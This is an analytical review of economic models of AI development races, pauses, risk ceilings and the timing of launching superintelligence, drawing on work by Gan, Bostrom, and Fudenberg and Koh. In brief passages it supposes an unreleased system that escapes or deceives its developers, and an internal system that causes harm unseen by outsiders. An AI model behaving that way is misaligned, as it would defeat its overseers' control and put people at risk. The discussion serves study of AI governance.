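With a constant state risk, the slower developer is worse off however fast it learns, because knowledge makes the extra twelve months less dangerous but doesn't remove the danger entirely. With transition risk, the extra time adds no danger, so the knowledge gained only reduces the total. In the last row, nearly all the danger comes at the highest levels, so the knowledge gained earlier lowers the hazard by more than the longer exposure raises it. Without learning, the slower developer in that row would have faced twice the hazard of the faster one, 1.18 against 0.59.

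Gan's calibration resembles a mixture of the last two rows, because state risk and transition risk contribute equally at full speed and most of the hazard comes late.

### The value of a month

The value of a month is the cumulative hazard that a developer removes by taking one more month to reach the same capability. It is easiest to calculate for a short pause after which the lab resumes exactly the path it was on. The pause adds $\sigma$ to the stock, which removes about that fraction of all the hazard still ahead. It also exposes the world to the current model for another month. So

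$$\text{value of a month}=\sigma\times(\text{hazard still ahead})-(\text{state hazard now}).$$

At the start of Gan's takeoff, the hazard ahead is 1.386 and the state hazard is only 0.002 a month, so a month's pause is worth $0.086\times1.386-0.002$, or 0.117. At month 15, halfway through the capability range, the hazard ahead is still 1.04, but the state hazard has risen to 0.053 and the value of a month's pause has dropped to 0.036. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the value turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the path remains, that pausing to learn does more harm than good. Moving the idle research compute into safety work raises the starting value to 0.255 but keeps the value positive for less than a month longer.

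A lab can also slow down throughout the takeoff by giving capability research a smaller share of compute. Because compute keeps growing, halving that share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. The table shows the value of one further month at four speeds, with the safety share fixed at 5 percent.

| Share in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Value of a month |
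|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent | 0.083 |
| 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent | 0.0275 |
| 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent | 0.0075 |
| 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent | 0.0025 |

Each added month removes less hazard than the one before, because less remains. A developer with no rivals that cared only about the final prize, and discounted it at 0.25 percent a month, would keep slowing down until an added month removed only 0.0025 of hazard. It would reach that point at 69 months, the last row of the table. The model leaves out what customers lose while they wait, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best speed for society.

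If safety research produces nothing ($\sigma=0$), the value of a month is negative at every research share in the calibration. Cutting the share to 7.7 percent would then lengthen the takeoff to 30 months and raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Requiring the lab to do its research with models 21 months out of date would raise the probability by about 17 points, because that rule slows progress most near the end, when state risk is highest.

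A pause at the beginning is an exception. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. The lab waits while its models are fairly harmless and its compute quadruples, then moves through the dangerous levels faster. The extra speed lowers the risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. This benefit could disappear if $\zeta$ were above 1, because the faster development after the pause would then add transition risk.

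### What the numbers rest on

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. In the same example, the chance falls to about 40 percent under a stricter safety regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

To derive a safety yield from this, Gan treats the regime as a twelve-month pause at the start, with compute frozen and safety research continuing at its usual share. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Waiting accounts for 0.02 of that, so the knowledge gained during the year has to reduce the original hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, which requires a yield of 0.086 a month.

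The drop from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an assumption, so the model is not evidence that a year's delay would achieve it. Translating the drop into the effect of a pause requires a further assumption, because assessors might lower the risk by keeping a badly secured AI model out of use, which would add nothing to the stock of safety knowledge. If part of the drop came from this, a month of research would lower the risk by less than Gan's yield implies.

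Many forecasters also think catastrophe is much less likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent and a year of learning removes the same fraction of the hazard, a month at the start is worth 0.024, about a fifth of the original figure.

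The conclusion that a pause helps is more robust than the estimate of how much it helps. With Gan's hazard functions, the first month of a pause would still be worth taking if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed, because there is so little danger at the start and so much later. But this result depends on how the danger is assumed to grow, which nobody has measured either. The case for waiting is weaker for someone who thinks that today's models already carry much of the risk.

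### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has to commit to a hazard ceiling and a one-year limit on delay before it knows how productive safety research will be. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of, for example, 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The one-year limit reflects the group's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's progress stopped.

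The lab may be unable to keep both promises. Even with all of its compute in safety research, it needs 17.2 months to learn enough to bring the final model under the ceiling of 0.049 a month. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the year's grace. If safety research is only half as productive as in the calibration, the lab needs 34 months and has to break one of the promises. It can keep both only if the yield is at least $17.2/30$, or 57 percent, of the calibrated value. A regulator who can't rule out a lower yield can't guarantee both promises under any rule.

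This calculation is generous because it leaves the lab no compute for development. Learning for a year and then repeating the full-speed path is feasible because compute quadruples during that year. One eighth of the compute then supports as much capability research as one half did before, so the lab can follow the full-speed path exactly a year late while using the other seven eighths for safety research.

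This policy satisfies both promises if the yield is at least 69 percent of the calibrated figure. Bringing state risk alone under the ceiling would take 4.05 units of knowledge, but the policy needs 4.74 because a lab advancing at full speed also has transition risk equal to its state risk at the end. At a yield of 69 percent, the first year supplies 1.96 units, the next 18 months supply 2.78, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. Nobody has shown whether another policy would work at yields between 57 and 69 percent.

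The policy does well only if what the lab learns from its early models still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff, the required yield rises from 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum from the generous calculation. If the yield triples as models improve, the ratio is 2.9, because the lab does much of its learning while the yield is still low.

A regulator could drop the deadline and keep the ceiling on monthly hazard. Development would then be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as expected and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. Fixing the lab's compute shares instead would keep capability on schedule however productive safety research turned out to be, but would leave the risk uncertain. A monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for 30 months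 would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The learning policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### When to launch superintelligence

Waiting also means that some people die of other causes before they get the benefits of AI, and Gan's calculation of risk leaves out these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must choose when to have a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, surgeons may get better at the operation, but the patient could die first.

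In the basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch of superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that average to about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97 percent.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Let $P$ be the current risk of a failed launch and $\kappa$ the rate at which research reduces it. Let $M_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and $M_1$ the rate after it, 1 in 1,400. A short wait improves the odds of a successful launch at the rate $\kappa P$, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

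$$P^*=\frac{M_0-M_1}{M_0+\kappa}.$$

The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column from this formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait if risk is now 20 percent | Wait if risk is now 50 percent | Wait if risk is now 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None | 14.3 years |
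| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is usually longest when safety research reduces risk at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, it gives no reason to wait, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. A 3 percent discount rate tends to lengthen the best delay, because centuries of extra life then count for less. For example, when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting at that rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. But discounting can shorten the delay if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

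These thresholds are high because the model includes only people alive today, about 2.5 percent of whom die each year. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead finds the launch time that gives humanity as a whole the best chance of surviving. Its rule has almost the same form, but replaces the yearly death rate with the yearly risk of human extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent, rather than 19 percent.

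Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The table supports a more qualified reading, since the best choice in it is to wait years if the risk is high and research makes reasonable progress. But the case for launching at a 19 percent risk of killing everyone does depend on giving no weight to future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out of the analysis. He acknowledges that other considerations would matter for an overall judgment.

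Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can work only on weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not yet released it, researchers can study the system itself and perhaps use it to help with their work. In one scenario, safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year for the five years before the system is ready. The rate then rises to 70 percent a year for about four months and falls to 25 percent for another year, before slowing again. Research in those four months removes 30 percent of the risk, more than in the previous five years. If the risk is 50 percent at the outset, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready.

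If the planner could also skip the five years of preparation, the best plan in this case would be to build the system at once and then take the same pause. Slower development would be a mistake, even though delaying release would be valuable, because most of the useful knowledge comes from having the system. In Gan's model, where the yield is steady, the best time to pause is at the start.

Bostrom's scenario assumes that a finished but unreleased system is safe to study, or in Gan's terms, that it has no state risk while researchers work on it. If the system could escape or deceive its developers, the months spent studying it would be dangerous, and the case for reaching that stage quickly would be weaker.

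Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom mentions that work could move to less scrupulous developers, and that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden leap in capability when it ends. An early pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to accept a later one. The late pause that Bostrom favours would be hard to carry out, because the developer would have to stop when it had a finished system and competitors were close behind.

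## Rivals racing ahead of a rising safety threshold

The labs and planners in the previous section could wait without falling behind a rival. A developer with rivals has to consider what they will do while it waits, which may depend on how fast safety knowledge is growing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* centers on this problem.

At every moment, each of the model's two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. The safety threshold $X$ rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, so safety always improves, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. While the frontier is above the threshold, both firms face a state risk, here the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

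Before any disaster, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

$$e^{aA_1-bA_2}, \qquad a>b>0,$$

and firm 2 earns the mirror image. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, a firm that advances one unit alone multiplies its own profits by 7.4 and cuts its rival's to 37 percent of what they were. If both advance one unit, both earn 2.7 times as much. Development itself costs nothing. The discount rate $r$ has to be higher than $a-b$, or racing forever without a disaster would have infinite value.

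### What racing and pacing firms do

A racing firm develops at full speed whatever its position. A pacing strategy is more complicated because it must specify what happens when one firm is ahead.

When the firms are tied below the threshold, they race up to it and then both move at speed $g$. When they are tied a short distance above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because the benefit of waiting would not justify such a long delay.

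A firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because only the frontier matters for safety. Meanwhile, the leader waits for the other firm. If the leader is on the threshold, it moves with the threshold at speed $g$, and if it is above the threshold, it pauses. Sometimes a leader above the threshold does better to race a little further before waiting, and a leader far above it never waits.

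The leader therefore can't stay both ahead and safe, because pacing limits it to speed $g$ and a follower at full speed is faster. The follower has no reason to slow down, since doing so would make the leader wait longer and be less willing to wait at all.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the threshold at capability 0.20, the follower is at 0.10, and $g$ is 0.5. The gap closes after 0.2 units of time, and the two firms then pace together safely. If the follower would instead keep racing after catching up, the leader's slowdown brings only a brief period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races even though the difference is only 1.5 percent.

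### The two cutoffs

Take the simplest case, a hazard that has the same value $\delta$ at every distance above the threshold. Two firms start tied on the threshold. If they race forever, their profits grow at the rate $a-b$ under a constant hazard, and each firm's future is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-(a-b)+\delta}$$

per unit of current profit. If they pace forever, profits grow more slowly but there is no hazard, and the value is

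$$\frac{1}{r-g(a-b)}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as both firms running at full speed if $\delta \ge (1-g)(a-b)$. The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to $g$.

A second cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival who will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the rate at which the safety threshold rises, it avoids $\delta$ for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up $(1-g)a$ of growth. This is more than before, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits at the full rate. The leader slows down only if $\delta$ exceeds $(1-g)a$.

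Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and it has to be a best reply from every possible position, including positions that the firms never reach. There are three ranges:

- If $\delta < (1-g)(a-b)$, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has tied firms pace along the threshold forever.
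- If $\delta$ is between $(1-g)(a-b)$ and $(1-g)a$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If $\delta > (1-g)a$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard varies with distance, the theorem uses an effective hazard in place of $\delta$. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

Numbers make the cutoffs easier to compare. Let $a=2$, $b=1$, $r=3$ and $\delta=0.3$.

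| Speed of threshold, $g$ | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.455 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.435 | 0.476 | Pacing |

If a unit of time is 30 years, the discount rate in this example is 10 percent a year, the hazard is 1 percent a year, and profits grow by about 3.3 percent a year when both firms race. With $g$ at 0.5, pacing would avoid the 1 percent hazard but lower each firm's annual growth by about 1.7 percentage points, so they race. With $g$ at 0.9, pacing lowers growth by only 0.3 points, so they pace. With $g$ at 0.8, slowing down is worthwhile if both firms do it, because each loses only 0.7 points, but not for a leader that does it alone, because it would lose 1.3 points.

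The same arithmetic gives less comforting results for an industry that grows quickly. If the threshold rises at half speed and profits double every year when both firms race, the lower cutoff is a hazard of about 0.35 a year, so pacing is not worthwhile for the firms until racing carries a 29 percent chance of disaster each year.

### Why low risk rules out cooperation

Below the lower cutoff, either firm can abandon pacing and race. Its rival can at most match its speed, so the firm's profits grow at least as fast as if both were racing, and it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. It can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If pacing is worth less than that, no promise or threat can keep the firm pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this remains true when firms can condition their behaviour on everything that has happened so far. If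 the firms also discount the future enough, perpetual joint racing is the only possible outcome. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, this requires $r+\delta$ to be above 5, so the result does not apply to the example in the table.

Both firms are better off racing in this range, so their racing isn't a failure to coordinate. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would also have them race here and switch to pacing exactly at the lower cutoff. Racing pressure determines the outcome only between the two cutoffs. The gap between them is $(1-g)b$ wide, so it shrinks as the threshold speeds up and disappears if a rival's progress doesn't reduce a firm's profits.

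Faster safety progress can therefore first open a gap between what rivals do and what they would jointly choose, and later close it. In the table, both firms prefer to race at $g=0.5$. At $g=0.8$, they may still race, although each would earn about 5 percent more if both paced. At $g=0.9$, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The firms' joint profits are a poor measure of what is good for anyone else, because the only cost of a disaster in the model is the firms' lost earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. They also find that firms can cooperate in ways that are far from safe. When the discount rate and hazard add up to less than $a$ and the hazard is in the middle range, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing.

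### How danger deters a racer

The upper cutoff depends on what a firm would do if it were ahead. A tied firm gains no safety by slowing down against a rival that always races, because the rival advances the frontier anyway. Racing stops being an equilibrium above the cutoff only because a leader would want to slow down for a while, and the equilibrium test requires racing to be the best choice for a leader too. Nash equilibrium is a weaker test that does not cover positions that never arise, so under it two tied firms can race at any level of hazard.

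*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms every player, and finds that the danger does not deter racing. The harm from a catastrophe enters a player's payoff whether the player deploys or delays, so it cancels out of the decision. Greater risk even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. The same reasoning applies to Fudenberg and Koh's tied firm when its rival always races. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result requires either a leader whose restraint lowers the danger or a rival that will respond by holding back too.

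Whether the firms slow down also depends on how far ahead of the threshold they start. In the example with $g=0.9$, two tied firms will pause only if the threshold can reach them within about two and a half years. If they are further ahead than that, they race forever, even though they would have kept pace with the threshold if they had started on it. With $g=0.8$, the longest wait they accept is about 15 months. A slowdown that would have worked early can therefore become impossible later solely because the firms have moved too far ahead of the threshold.

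Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis of permanent pacing to profits that need not grow at a constant rate. When the hazard is low enough to make a threat of mutual racing credible, firms can pace forever if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each of them at every future capability level. If some future level promised a sudden jump in profits, the firms might pace until they approached it, but they couldn't count on pacing past it.

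### Why a faster threshold favours pacing

A safety threshold that rises faster affects a race in two ways. It keeps a racing firm closer to the threshold, which can make racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive. It also lets a pacing firm grow faster, so it gives up less by not racing. With a flat hazard, only the second effect applies, because a racing firm faces the same danger however far it is above the threshold. In the table, the value of racing is 0.435 in every row, while the value of pacing rises.

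When the hazard grows with distance, both effects apply. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second is at least as strong as the first if each extra unit of distance adds no more danger than the one before. In that case, a faster threshold can only widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is. A higher hazard and a lower discount rate work in the same direction.

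It doesn't follow that a fast enough threshold ends racing. Suppose the hazard rises in a straight line, by $k$ for each unit of distance. When $g$ is close to 1, a racing firm pulls away from the threshold very slowly, so it takes on very little danger for a long time. The growth it gains over a pacing firm is tiny too, and the two shrink in proportion. As $g$ approaches 1, racing remains an equilibrium for slopes up to

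$$k = a\,(r-a+b),$$

and pacing is an equilibrium for slopes down to $(a-b)(r-a+b)$.

With $a=2$, $b=1$ and $r=3$, both strategies are equilibria at $g=0.5$ if the slope is between about 2.9 and 7.4. The range is 2.2 to 4.8 at $g=0.9$, and 2 to 4 in the limit. Speeding up the threshold from $g=0.5$ to $g=0.9$ therefore ends the racing equilibrium if the slope is 5, but no amount of safety progress ends it if the slope is 3. The outcome depends heavily on whether the first step past the threshold is already dangerous, as with a flat hazard, or almost harmless.

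The result can reverse if danger accelerates with distance above the threshold, a case that Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions exclude. Let the hazard be 20 times the square of the distance, with the other numbers as before. At $g=0.5$, racing forever is worth about 0.37 to each firm and pacing forever 0.40. At $g=0.9$, racing is worth 0.481 and pacing 0.476. The faster threshold makes racing better than pacing because racers stay close enough to it that overshooting adds almost no danger. The firms might do better still by holding a small, steady distance above the threshold. Danger could plausibly accelerate in this way, since a model slightly beyond what its developer can handle may cause only small accidents, while one far beyond might be impossible to stop.

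### Models that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But an AI company often has stronger models internally than the ones it sells, and outsiders may not learn of these until the company releases them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it, during which a rival cannot see the capability.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival keeps pacing for another $L$ units of time, then sees the first faster model and starts racing. By then the cheating firm is ahead by $(1-g)L$, and it keeps that lead because its rival can't go faster than full speed. A longer lag gives the cheating firm a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

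If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because the firms would rather stay safe than take even a large hidden lead. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag. For the example with a flat hazard of 0.3 and a 30-year unit of time, the limits are as follows.

| Speed of threshold, $g$ | Longest lag that permits pacing |
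|---|---|
| 0.70 | None |
| 0.75 | 2.9 years |
| 0.80 | 9.3 years |
| 0.85 | Any lag |

If growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as fast, the middle two limits would be three and a half months and eleven months, close to the delays that matter in AI development. Pacing can withstand more secrecy when safety progress is faster, because a firm that cheats gains less ground on one that keeps pace with the threshold.

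Firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could report this progress, and give the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their economic model probably understates the value of such an evaluator, because in it an AI system creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. In practice, a company may use an internal system to speed up its own research, and that system could do harm before anyone outside knew it existed.

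### A race in which safety never improves

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied a race with no safety progress. They begin with a conversation in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

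In this model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The only danger is transition risk, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. They still earn profits from what they have built.

If the firms can see each other stop, the frontier cannot pass the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was about to stop and that it could pull ahead alone. With the profit function from the September paper and a hazard that rises with capability, the frontier reaches exactly the point where the hazard equals $a$ in every equilibrium. If the firms decided jointly, they would stop where the hazard equals $a-b$. If $a=2$, $b=1$ and the hazard doubles with each unit of capability, they go one unit too far, and that last unit carries a 76 percent chance of disaster.

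The September cutoffs approach $a-b$ and $a$ as $g$ falls to zero. A rising threshold multiplies both levels by $1-g$, so firms accept restraint at lower hazards. When the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, firms never stop in *Racing to Ruin* but may pace in the September paper. They may pace because a firm that has slowed down can threaten to speed up again if its rival cheats, which a firm that has stopped for good cannot do.

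The July paper also includes a variation in which danger persists after the firms stop, as it does above the threshold in the September model. Without safety progress, a firm then stops when

$$a \le \frac{d\delta/dA}{r+\delta},$$

where $d\delta/dA$ is the rate at which the hazard rises with capability. The growth of the hazard now deters racing, not its level. A severe but flat hazard deters nobody, because a firm that stops still has to live with it. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere actually prolongs the race, since firms that expect disaster anyway have less to protect. This is the clearest sign of what accumulating knowledge contributes in the September model. A moving threshold gives firms a way out of state risk, so a high hazard becomes a reason to wait for it.

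Secrecy has a more complicated effect in the July model. Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If delays are long enough, both firms may race forever, although they would have stopped at once if they could see each other's actions. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, this happens only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. Much shorter delays are harmful if each firm also fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop.

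Suppose a firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news about the rival arrives with an average delay of three years, one equilibrium still has rational firms stop immediately. With a one-year delay, firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. With a six-month delay, a rational firm is again willing to stop first. The problem at one year is that firms want to see their rival stop before they stop themselves. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the September model, better monitoring always helps pacing, but every firm there is known to be rational.

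### States that can wait and learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a dynamic race between two states that want to be first to use a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period it either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. A state that waits has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

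Knowledge makes the most capable version of the AI more powerful and any given version safer. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version at high risk, or the level-1 version, which it now understands better, at lower risk. At level 3, no risk remains. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's utility by the level of enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

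Stafford and colleagues find that whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the laggard, the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to win, the laggard waits. The risk then rises if it catches up, since both states now have a technology worth deploying. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, it deploys a version it barely understands. Catching up makes the race safer in this case, because the former laggard can get the same capability at lower risk. If enmity or the laggard's chance of winning is low enough, both states wait until the technology is completely safe.

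Their proof requires some restrictions on the risks and the speed of learning, and it applies to the least dangerous equilibrium of each race. Even so, it shows that Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on a strong assumption, that a follower at full speed endangers nobody. This is reasonable if safety knowledge is public and a weaker system is always safer, but less so if the follower knows less about safety than the leader. The follower could then cause a disaster with a system that the leader would have handled safely, so the leader would be at risk while waiting for the follower.

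Safer technology can also backfire in the race between states. In one example, the leader and the laggard both deploy the riskiest version they can if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, they both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they choose the safer version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

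### A threshold that nobody pays for

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at speed $g$ whether the firms race or pause, and neither firm can spend money to speed it up. Both firms face the same threshold, as if each immediately learned everything the other discovered about safety. In the example, raising $g$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would make each pacing firm worth about 5 percent more, but the model does not specify who would fund the safety research.

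Holding $g$ fixed also means assuming that slower development does not slow safety research. If researchers need new models to study, the threshold may rise more slowly when firms pace than when they race. With the numbers in the table, pacing is worthwhile only if the threshold rises at 0.7 or more while firms pace. If it rose at 0.9 during a race but at only 0.65 once the firms slowed, they would go back to racing.

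The opposite could also happen if firms that pace move idle computing power and staff into safety research, as the labs in Gan's scenarios do. The threshold would then rise faster because the firms had slowed down, and pacing would become easier to sustain the longer it lasted. A model where firms choose only their speed can't represent either possibility.

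## How faster safety progress can speed up a race

In most versions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can hold back more easily when the safety threshold rises faster. In Gan's race model, labs instead respond to a higher safety yield by speeding up, which offsets part of the added protection.

Gan puts $N$ labs into the takeoff model described earlier. Each lab picks the share of its compute that goes to capability research and keeps that share until the takeoff ends. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. If none happens, each lab has a business worth $B$, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth $\Pi$, such as market leadership.

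Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly arrival dates affect who wins. When $\kappa$ is 0, the prize is a lottery and arriving early doesn't help, while at very high values the first lab to arrive is almost sure to win. In the baseline, $\kappa$ is 0.075 a month, and a lab that arrives a year before both of its two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.

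### The price of one more month

Suppose three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. Discounting would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning would also fall from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, and because the prize is worth three times as much as each lab's business, this would reduce its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The delay would therefore reduce its expected payoff by 2.75 percent in total.

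In return, the lab reduces the danger, but only a third as much as if all three labs slowed down, because its rivals carry on as before. It accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, which means that the whole value has to be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of labs, the condition is

$$\text{value of a month} \;\ge\; Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi, \qquad \pi=\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB},$$

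where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value, one half in this case.

A common rule delays every lab by the same month, so no lab's odds of winning change and the labs together get the full reduction in hazard. The only remaining drawback is discounting, so a month of delay is worthwhile once its value reaches $r$, or 0.25 percent. Racing labs delay only if a month is worth 33 times as much. They stop lengthening the takeoff at 18 months, when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule, the takeoff lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

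Racing labs demand 8.25 percent: 0.25 from discounting, 0.5 from each lab's neglect of the danger to the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The neglect and the contest also magnify each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. If the prize were awarded by lottery, the takeoff would last 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the takeoff would last 37 months and the probability would be 33 percent.

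Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chooses $\kappa$ to make that share an equilibrium, so the 7.5 percent does not measure how strongly the market rewards a head start. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a much weaker contest is enough to produce the same speed, and racing labs demand only 1.7 percent a month. If that probability is below about 12 percent, the labs would exceed the assumed speed even without a contest.

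A different model supports the direction of the effect. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model a race between states to use a dangerous military technology. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory.

### What safety knowledge leaves unchanged

Neither the safety-knowledge stock $S$ nor the safety yield $\sigma$ appears on the right-hand side of the condition. More knowledge makes the winner more likely to survive and collect the prize, but the probability of survival multiplies a lab's whole payoff, so what the lab gains by hurrying and what it stands to lose in a catastrophe grow in the same proportion. The relative reward for being first therefore stays the same, and knowledge changes only how much a month of delay improves the chance of survival.

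Other changes, such as the number of labs, do alter the reward for speed. If there are two labs instead of three, each with the same compute as before, they require a 5 percent gain from a month of delay. They put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, take 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs require a 10.6 percent gain. They put all their compute except the safety share into capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

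Restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs adopts the common-rule speed on its own, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Gan applies the condition to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to any limit on speed. In the model, such measures can make each month of development less dangerous, but they don't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from arriving early.

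### More productive and less productive safety research

Gan varies the safety yield without changing the contest. The second column of the table shows results with capability research fixed at 50 percent of compute, and the next two show results when labs can adjust that share in response.

| Safety yield, relative to baseline | Risk if speed does not change | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
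|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86 percent | 95 percent | 89 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 1 | 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 1.25 | 63 percent | 61 percent | 66 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 1.5 | 51 percent | 78 percent | 59 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 2 | 32 percent | 95 percent | 44 percent | 3.5 percent |

If safety research yields a quarter more, the takeoff shortens by about a month, and the faster race cancels 26 percent of the safety gain. At the higher yields in the table, it cancels between 26 and 34 percent. It never cancels the whole gain. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes less productive, which reduces safety further.

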